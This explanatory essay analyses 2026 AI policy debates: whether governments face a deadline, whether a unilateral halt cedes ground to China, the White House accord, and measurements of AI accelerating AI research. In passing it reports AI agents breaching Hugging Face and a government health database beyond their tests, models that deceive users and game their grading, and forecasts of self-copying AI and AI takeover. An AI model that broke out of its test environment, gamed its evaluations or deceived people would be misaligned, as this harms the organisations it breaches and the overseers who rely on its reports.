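# Whether AI policy has a deadline, and whether a country that halts AI development falls behind

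## The two arguments and the events that brought them together

Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about whether anyone should slow the development of the most capable AI, and if so, who should do it and how soon. Two arguments shape the disagreement. According to the deadline argument, AI improves so fast and political institutions move so slowly that governments must act within about a year, after which the harm will have happened or can no longer be prevented. According to the falling-behind argument, if one country alone stops developing advanced AI, other countries will continue and gain the advantage. American politicians who argue this way nearly always have China in mind.

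The two arguments answer different questions, though commentators often set them against each other. The deadline argument is about when to act, while the falling-behind argument opposes one particular action, a country halting AI development on its own. A senator could believe without contradiction that Congress has a year left to act and that it must not use that year to pass a unilateral ban. Either argument could still be unsound, since each combines several claims in a sentence or two, and some of those claims are much better supported than others.

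Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. In 2026 the American companies doing that work include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google, Meta and xAI. They need compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Compute interests policymakers because chips are physical objects that a government can count or refuse to export, which is hard to do with ideas.

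In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, in repeated rounds. A model writes code and runs experiments for its successor, which is better at both, so the next round goes faster unless the problems get harder or chips run short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that this had begun across the industry and had sped up progress drastically since roughly the summer. If he is right, both arguments become stronger, because faster rounds leave legislators less time and could turn a lead of a few months into one that a rival never closes. Amodei had earlier compared political institutions, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

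### Halts, pacing and prohibitions

People who want to restrain frontier AI ask for quite different things, though reports often call them all a "slowdown". A halt stops the development of more capable frontier models but leaves models already in use alone. It lasts either for a fixed time, in which case it is a pause, or until some condition is met. American politicians usually use "moratorium" to mean a halt imposed by law.

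Pacing means deliberately developing frontier models more slowly than companies could. Amodei said it "does not mean halting model training". Companies would take the time to align each model (make its behaviour match what its developers intend) and add safeguards, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

A prohibition outlaws one kind of system and leaves the rest of the field alone. The usual target is superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The line is hard to draw because nobody can be sure beforehand which training run would cross it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. To get around the uncertainty, it treats any development that exceeds the treaty's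 limits without authorisation as an attempt to build superintelligence. A prohibition in that form could cover much ordinary frontier work, which would make it nearly the same as a halt in practice.

Each of these measures can be unilateral, conditional on what other countries do, or mutual. In a unilateral halt, one country stops regardless of what its rivals do. For example, Congress might forbid new training runs above some size while Chinese companies continue. In a conditional halt, a country offers to stop, or to stay stopped, only if named rivals do the same. In a mutual halt, all the leading countries stop under an agreement. With pacing, American companies might slow down regardless, only for as long as Chinese companies slow down too, or at a common rate that the two governments agree on. A parliament can outlaw superintelligence at home, pass a law that lapses if other countries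 do not follow, or ratify a treaty like the draft above.

The falling-behind argument is strongest against a unilateral halt. It has little force against a mutual halt that every country observes, so critics of mutual halts have to argue instead that China would refuse to sign or would sign and cheat.

### From the 2023 letter to September 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. In the terms above, this was a mutual pause, though among companies.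 Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, one of the signers, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Amodei thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI with studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks the models are advanced enough to be worth studying, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

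The same institute organised a much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the founding work on today's AI, signed it, as did Steve Bannon, formerly President Trump's chief strategist. Unlike the 2023 request, which named an existing model and a number of months, the statement concerned a system that nobody had yet built and gave no date.

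Meanwhile, policymakers in Washington were working on more ordinary rules. Khan (2026) recounts in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security in early June 2026, and that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework a day later. The blueprint included a proposal to write recent and pending state laws into federal law. At the same time, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were circulating a draft Great American AI Act.

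On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his essay. He cited recursive self-improvement and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into the company Hugging Face during a test, and he warned that far worse could be possible within six to twelve months. His three-step plan begins with outside evaluators inside each company and ends with coordination with authoritarian governments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Musk both responded the same day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Altman committed only to the evaluators, which do not by themselves slow development. Headlines soon described three of the industry's best-known heads as asking for a slowdown, which was accurate but left out the limits of Altman's commitment.

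The essay appeared in a bad week for the industry's reputation. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned over what he saw as irresponsible development at the company and its competitors. A former member of one of the company's safety teams wrote, in a post quoted by ABC News, that safety researchers feel their employers are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence" because if they stop, less conscientious people take their place. This is the falling-behind argument that politicians make about countries, applied to companies. Within days Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders, who agree on very little, were jointly urging the government to slow the race before it was too late. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, thought their pairing was perhaps the strangest sight of the week.

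### The American government's answer

Trump rejected the idea at once. At his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also spoke of "negative forces" predicting things that will not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). On Monday 14 September he posted on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Breuninger and Haddad, 2026, *Trump says no need for more AI regulation*). In these remarks he denied that the danger is real and said there is a race, but he gave no reasoning about what harm any particular kind of slowdown would do.

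Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN on 13 September that Congress must resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" because it would let China overtake the United States. The remark appears in *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026), a Fox News story that ChinaTechNews.com republished. Two days later he repeated the point to reporters, and Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports it more fully. He said that a moratorium would lose the American edge, with "serious national security implications for every American family", and that companies can regulate themselves and should slow down if they want to.

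Johnson's argument does not answer Amodei, who had not asked for a moratorium and had said so in the essay. It is also puzzling, because if slowing down loses the edge to China, it should do so whether the companies choose to slow down or Congress makes them. Perhaps Johnson expects a voluntary slowdown to be milder or easier to reverse. That would be reasonable, but his objection would then be about how much the United States slows and for how long, and would no longer rule out every slowdown. Amodei faces the same problem even though he prefers pacing. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down as well, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

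Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a position similar to Johnson's, but with a different emphasis. According to Qi, drawing on Reuters, Bessent said that AI laboratories should answer for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. He was talking about the race in general, which does not by itself imply a view on moratoriums.

The government's formal response came on 29 September, when Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI of every sort, which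 Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt on the same day. The term is unrelated to the superintelligence of the 2025 statement.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news-agency report, quotes the accord at length. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, in training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems;
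2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its next model, so the accord neither halts nor paces development. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is legally voluntary, creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalties for a company that ignores it. The signers did write that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the pact was only "a start",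 while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

### Shared ground and private interests

Very few of the people above want to stop AI or to leave it without rules. Amodei thinks the danger may be months away and wants training to continue. On the other side, Johnson rejects a moratorium and a transnational regulator, yet he expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to discuss AI at their September meeting and thought they needed to "make commitments to one another". Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee who campaigns against the rapid spread of data centres, told Fox News that she wants guardrails for children, workers and national security, and also wants China not to win. Even at the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive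 step, but noted that it leaves open other questions about governing frontier AI.

Most of the participants also stand to gain from the position they take. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors of a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that applies to everyone suits whoever is ahead when it starts. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. But a company about to list its shares also has reasons to want speed, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus gave investors an unusual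 warning for a share offering, of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Opponents of a halt have at least as much at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that a halt would leave idle. Companies that police themselves avoid regulators who might be stricter. According to Basu, Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. He has also promised to win the AI race, so calling a halt would be awkward for him.

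A motive for making a claim is a reason to check it more carefully, but doesn't refute it. We can check how fast models improve or how far behind China is without settling who is sincere. Karpf recognizes this. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry set its own speed limit. The Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed are less careful. One of them, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, says that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". That may be a fair guess about the companies, but it doesn't show whether slowing down would be wise. It also appeared in a state newspaper, and China's government has its own reasons to oppose American chip controls.

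## What "too late" means, and the dates that have been named

People who warn that governments have a year left rarely write out their reasoning, though it is short. Let T be the date on which a serious danger arrives. Let D be the policy delay, the time between a government's decision to act and its rule taking effect. The deadline argument is as follows.

1. A serious danger may arrive by T.
2. A useful rule takes D to come into force.
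3. A rule that comes into force after T cannot repair the loss.
4. So governments must start work by T minus D.

If the danger arrives at the end of 2028 and a law takes two years, Congress has until the end of 2026 to begin. The premises behind that deadline are open to dispute, including the usually unstated one that a rule in force before the danger arrives would prevent or at least reduce it. A law can take effect in time and still do nothing. Amodei thinks this was a real prospect in 2023 and 2024, when his company could foresee that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon but did not know what form the risk would take or how to test for it. Laws from those years might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the actual sources of danger. He mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to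 manage them easily. If the dilemma holds for AI in its worst form, lawmakers will never know enough to write a useful rule while there is still time to put it into force before the danger arrives.

The first premise is only that the danger *may* arrive by T. If it were certain to arrive by then, starting later than T minus D would be useless. Since it is not certain, starting later is riskier, but how much riskier depends on probabilities that the argument does not supply. The third premise is also a strong claim. It is plausible for an engineered pandemic or for AI systems that permanently escape human control, but false for fraud, job losses and most hacking, where a rule that comes too late for the first case can still prevent many later ones. The argument therefore covers only irreparable losses, and a general warning about "AI risks" is too broad for it.

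### Three senses of "too late"

In the argument above, "too late" means the danger comes before the rule. For example, if criminals use a new model to attack hospitals in March, and a law on testing such models takes effect in June, the law is too late for those hospitals.

People also say "too late" when an option is physically gone. For example, a government can order a company not to publish a model's weights, the files needed to run it. Once the company publishes them, anyone can download them, and no order can recall the copies. Publication may never cause any harm, but the government has lost one way of preventing it.

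"Too late" can also mean that a policy window has closed. A policy window is a period when political attention makes a measure possible that would not be possible before or after. A scandal or an election may open one, and a war or a budget crisis may close it, even if the technology has not changed.

Governments can regain a lost political opportunity to regulate AI, but they can't undo the publication of a model's weights. Sometimes the opportunity arises because harm has already happened. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, suggests in *The closing window for AI governance* that meaningful international cooperation may become feasible only after incidents serious enough to force leaders to act. On that view, a date can be too late to prevent harm and still too early to reach an international agreement. The campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit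 Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. That is sensible advice if the next incident might cause irreparable harm, but it does not create the political support needed to act.

The centre also shifts from one sense of "too late" to another. It notes that the European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass while AI changes within months, which is a reason to expect the danger to arrive before the rule. It then concludes that the window for shaping outcomes "is rapidly narrowing". Because it names neither a date nor a measure that will become impossible, the warning can never expire and nobody can check it.

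### Why an uncertain date gives a slope and not a cliff

A deadline is a date before which a government can succeed and after which its effort is wasted. AI policy would have such a date if everyone knew T and D. Nobody knows T, so governments can't plan around a single known cutoff.

Suppose the danger has a 50% chance of arriving within 24 months, and the same chance of arriving in each month if it has not arrived already. (The numbers are for illustration and are not a forecast.) The monthly chance *h* satisfies (1 − *h*)²⁴ = 0.5, so it is about 2.8%, and the chance that the danger arrives within *n* months is 1 − 0.5^(*n*/24). If the policy delay is 12 months and work starts now, the rule takes effect in month 12, and the chance that the danger comes first is 1 − 0.5^(12/24), or about 29%. If work starts a year later, the rule takes effect in month 24 and the chance is 50%.

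A year of waiting therefore raises the chance by 21 percentage points, which is a great deal if the danger is a catastrophe. The first month adds about 2 points and the twelfth about 1.5, so no month within that year is special. A government would still have reason to act at the end of the year, since waiting another year would raise the chance from 50% to 65%.

The table compares this with two cases in which people know more about T. The policy delay is 12 months throughout, and each figure is the chance that the danger comes before the rule.

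| Work starts | Same chance every month | Danger certain to come between months 18 and 24, at an unknown moment | Danger certain to come in month 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| In 3 months | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| In 6 months | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| In 9 months | 45% | 50% | 100% |
| In 12 months | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Only the last column contains a true cliff, eight months from now. The middle column nearly has one, and anyone who could place the danger within a particular half-year could reasonably speak of a deadline. But forecasts of AI progress disagree by far more than half a year. If the monthly chance rose as models improved, later months of waiting would do more harm than earlier ones, but the result would still be a slope unless the rise were very sudden. Uncertainty about D smooths the curve further.

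An irreversible step at a known date would create a hard deadline. If a company announces that it will publish the weights of a dangerous model on 1 March, a ban that takes effect on 28 February prevents the release, while one that takes effect on 2 March leaves the copies in circulation. A government faces a similar deadline if it has promised to ship a rival a large number of advanced chips on a fixed day. In both cases an option is lost on a date that people can know in advance because somebody has scheduled it, which is not true of a catastrophe.

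Under the example's assumptions, a person who urges governments every year to act now is right every year. If a year passes and the danger has not arrived, the figures are still 29% for starting at once and 50% for waiting another year.

### Dates that rest on a forecast of danger

In October 2024 Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, which called on governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months because the window for preventing risks in advance was "closing fast". That period ended in spring 2026.

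Anthropic's main reason was how fast test scores had risen. On SWE-bench, a test of real programming problems, the best score it cited had gone from about 2% to 49% in a year. On the hardest part of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scores had gone from 38.8% in November 2023 to 77.3% the following September, compared with 81.2% for human experts. About a year earlier, Anthropic had warned that frontier models might pose real risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons within two to three years. That meant between late 2025 and late 2026, and eighteen months from October 2024 falls within that range. But Anthropic does not derive the eighteen months from that forecast or from anything else, and it concedes that "we don't know exactly when the real dangers will arrive".

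Anthropic also worried that governments that delayed might end up with "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that held back progress and failed to prevent the risks. The fear here is that a policy window will open after an accident and legislators will use it badly, which is nearly the opposite of fearing that the window will close.

Anthropic had hoped for a federal law but doubted that Congress would act quickly enough, so it proposed state laws as a backstop. States did roughly that during the eighteen months. According to Amodei, California and New York passed transparency laws and Illinois followed in early 2026, while advocates were still campaigning for a federal standard. The laws he supported require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents.

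By June 2026 Amodei judged that the risks "are clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he said proved frontier AI endangers cybersecurity. He thought governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. In cybersecurity, then, the danger had come before adequate rules. Yet he did not name any option that had disappeared in the spring, and he saw more openness among policymakers than before. He then proposed stricter rules than Anthropic had asked for in 2024, including compulsory outside testing and a government power to block a model's release. He would have had no reason to propose them if he had believed that missing the deadline made further action useless.

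The other date of this kind is much closer. On 12 September 2026 Jim VandeHei (2026), chief executive of the news company Axios, wrote in his column *Behind the Curtain* that if the White House, Congress and the companies dithered, the chances of worst-case scenarios would "explode, likely early next year". He based this on the views of "almost every person we talk to privately who truly understands AI". He does not name these people, say how many he asked, or explain how he decided who truly understood AI. He may have left out people who understand it but do not expect a crisis in 2027. The view may still be common in AI laboratories, but the column is weak evidence that it is correct.

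The column was headlined "It's not too late", which is hard to reconcile with the deadline argument. Early 2027 was then about five months away. If a rule takes a year, governments needed to start early in 2026, and it was already too late when VandeHei wrote. His position is consistent if the policy delay can shrink to a few months, and he does ask for a regulator that moves as fast as the technology and can shut down a dangerous model. It is also consistent if the chance of disaster jumps but stays well short of certainty, because rules that come after the jump would still help. In that case, though, "early next year" is when the risk starts rising faster rather than a deadline. The date had not arrived by early December. The closest thing to the regulator he wanted was the White House accord of 29 September, which gives nobody the power to shut down a model.

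### Dates that come from a calendar

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, meaning prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, and to have it operational by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign, run by the nonprofits French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, began at the United Nations General Assembly that September. More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

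The organisers' answer to "Why 2026?" is that waiting could leave less room, "both technically and politically", for effective intervention. They cite models that deceive their users, companies' own ratings of the biological risk from their newest models, and a forecast in which the median expert expected AI capable of copying itself across the internet in 2027. These are reasons to act soon, but not for choosing 31 December in particular.

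Their suggested next steps are much more modest than the headline. By the end of 2026, they write, either states could initiate a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing countries could launch negotiations for a treaty. In the terms of the deadline argument, the headline demands a finished rule by T and the roadmap asks for a start at T minus D. A treaty that diplomats began to negotiate in December 2026 would need ratification and inspectors before it restrained anyone. If the forecast about self-copying AI is right, the capability would probably come first. (The capability is not itself a catastrophe, so a later treaty might still be worth having.)

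In early December, a few weeks before the deadline, governments were nowhere near an agreement, though they were discussing AI far more than before. *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*, from the United Nations in Ukraine, includes red lines among the bases on which member states are to set priorities. At the General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and the United States and China made a narrow deal on AI incidents. But the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects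 any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Because the leading AI power was opposed, a universal agreement was not politically possible in 2026, and passing the year-end deadline would change little.

On 9 September 2026 Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that Congress should pass mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourns. He pointed to the abilities of OpenAI's Astra model and to early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. He also borrowed his colleague Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited time in which the best models can help people repair vulnerable systems before attackers get equally capable models. That opportunity really could disappear,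 since Lehane expects models around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier, but its timing has no connection with when Congress adjourns.

Adjournment is a different kind of real threshold. When a Congress ends, its unfinished bills lapse, and their sponsors must introduce them again in the next one. It is less clear how much this sets a bill back. Just after Lehane's post, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was, according to her sources, the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Four days later Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called consensus on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year". He seems to have been right, since legislation had largely stalled by 30 November, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles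 for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

The November elections, however, gave the Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, and their leaders have joined the calls for a bill. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches sitting in committee while members talk about what the next Congress will do. Trump may well veto what they pass, but the political chances of passing AI legislation still look likely to be better after Lehane's date than before it.

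The White House had named nearly the same date for quite different reasons. In March, Kratsios said the administration wanted comprehensive AI legislation, based on its own policy framework, by the end of the year, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Set Sights on National AI Legislation by 2027*. The administration wants to encourage AI and the company urges "extreme caution", but both chose the end of the session because that is when bills pass or lapse.

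### What an expired deadline shows

One quiet period is weaker evidence against a warning than it looks, though sceptics tend to treat a date that passes without disaster as a false alarm, and sometimes it is. Suppose somebody is evenly split between the view that the danger has a 50% chance of arriving within 24 months, as in the example above, and the view that it has only a 5% chance. After eighteen months without the danger, that person should still give the more alarming view a probability of 38%. Eighteen quiet months would refute a claim that disaster was certain within that time, but Anthropic had made no such claim, and in any case those months were not quiet if Amodei is right about cybersecurity.

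Another reading is that the loss has already happened and people have not yet noticed. Serious incidents followed the spring of 2026. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and in September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Laws passed on Anthropic's timetable would probably not have stopped either incident, since a duty to publish safety procedures does not keep an agent inside its test environment. Neither incident did irreparable damage, and governments can still write rules against the next one, so the third premise of the deadline argument does not hold for these cases.

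The remaining explanation, that spring 2026 was never a threshold, fits Anthropic's date best. Eighteen months was a judgement about how long it would be prudent to wait. One test of any such date is whether a government could do something the day before that it cannot do the day after. Anthropic's date fails this test, and so does the red lines campaign's date of the end of 2026, beyond the loss of another year. VandeHei names a rise in risk but no power that a government would lose. Lehane's date meets the test, since the current Congress cannot pass a bill once it has ended, but the next Congress can take up the same text.

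The warnings can still be reasonable. On the slope in the worked example, every month of delay does some harm, and Anthropic's request in 2024 could have been excellent advice even though nothing in particular happened at the end of April 2026. But "Act now, because next year is riskier" may be true every year, so hearing it again gives a legislator no evidence about whether this year is different.

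### The objection from climate politics

Climate campaigners faced this problem earlier. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. Campaigners turned this into the slogan that the world had twelve years left. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama et al., 2019) objects to the slogan because climate damage grows with each increment of warming, and 2030 is not a threshold. If the date passes without an obvious disaster, the paper argues, some people will conclude that the scientists raised a false alarm, and others that it is too late to act. Talk of deadlines can also make drastic emergency measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, look unavoidable.

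Each of these has a counterpart in AI policy. Anthropic fears emergency measures in the form of knee-jerk regulation. Cynicism is the more likely problem, because AI deadlines are short and there are many of them. A legislator in office since 2024 has already seen one deadline pass and will see at least two more pass by the spring of 2027.

The comparison is imperfect. Climate scientists can measure the carbon in the air and estimate how much more would cause a given amount of warming, so a date for reaching 1.5°C summarises a physical calculation. "Eighteen months" is not based on any similar quantity. But a tonne of carbon emitted in 2031 does about as much harm as one emitted in 2029, whereas AI might cause a single irreparable event. Missing a deadline could therefore be much worse for AI, though this doesn't help establish when the deadline is.

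Defenders of deadlines can reply that dates coordinate action. A senator will not use scarce floor time on a bill unless colleagues do the same, and a foreign ministry will not assign staff to a negotiation that nobody else is preparing for. A shared date gives them all a reason to act together and makes it obvious who has not acted. The red lines organisers tied steps towards their date to a summit in India in February 2026, a UN meeting in Geneva in July and the General Assembly in September. They report six workshops in six months and contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries. It is hard to judge whether the date achieved this, because the same months brought alarming incidents and much better models, which probably influenced the speeches in New York more than the campaign's calendar did.

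The reply has merit, but it defends a different kind of date. A date coordinates people only if they accept it, it comes with a definite task, and someone will check afterwards whether they did the task. It need not mark any change in the danger. "Pass this bill before the session ends" fits that description fairly well, unlike "the chances will explode early next year."

The newest date, November 2027, falls in between. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's own news service, in a report republished by allAfrica (2026), described him as asking states to begin discussions, a much weaker request. Guterres leaves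 office at the end of December 2026, about eleven months before the year is up.

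## Whether the danger could arrive within about a year

Governments have only about a year if a serious danger could arrive within that time or soon after. Warnings of a danger this soon rest on forecasts of four different events that people tend to confuse: fully automated AI research, in which AI systems do all the work of building their successors, including choosing what to try; superintelligence; takeover, in which AI systems gain so much control that people cannot take it back; and cyber damage on a very large scale.

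These events need separate forecasts because one could happen without the others. Automated research might stall before it produced a superintelligent system, and a superintelligent system might follow its instructions. A swarm of hacking agents could do enormous damage without being better than people at much else.

Cyber damage is the danger with the nearest date. Amodei worries that between March and September 2027 a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He imagines a swarm much more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and about as badly aligned. He describes what such a swarm could do but gives no probability.

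*Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives the most precise forecast, about a 50% chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress for OpenAI and resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). His reason is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. "High" is vague, since some people would call a 10% chance of such a catastrophe high and others would use the word only for 60%.

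Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a story for the news site Defense One, that experts have moved their forecasts for superintelligence earlier and now think it may arrive as soon as 2027. That year is the early end of a range, so someone could think 2027 is possible but 2033 much more likely.

### Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Most of these forecasts depend on the claim that AI already speeds up AI research. Until this year the evidence for it was mostly anecdotal. There are now several measurements, which differ a good deal in what they count.

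The simplest measure counts hours. OpenAI's research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day that a human works. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures running time, not productivity. An agent that spends all night on a useless experiment adds as much to the total as one that finds a better training method. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also warns that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with such figures.

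In the same September post, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports more mixed figures from OpenAI in November. Agents finished 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running models after training). A human intern who failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks would need a lot of supervision, so "can carry out" must not mean that the system does these tasks reliably.

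Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. By Anthropic's own count, the share of its research work that AI leads rose from 1% to 26% in five months. If that share kept rising in a straight line, AI would lead half of the work after about five more months and all of it after about fifteen. Benjamin Todd, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

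Five months is a short record to extrapolate from, and a company presumably hands over the easiest work to AI first. The 26% is also a share of the work, not a measure of how much faster the work gets done. If that 26% took no time and people did everything else at their old pace, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI also helps with work that people lead, so the true speedup may well be higher, but the 26% isn't enough to calculate it.

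The best evidence about speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

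AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. That claim is broader than METR's finding, which is about scores on well-specified tasks. METR regards the link between those scores and wider abilities as uncertain. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

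METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Its staff are confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though they think factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. Readers cannot check much of this expert judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR took no payment from Anthropic and was open about the redactions. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers spoke of "signs of life".

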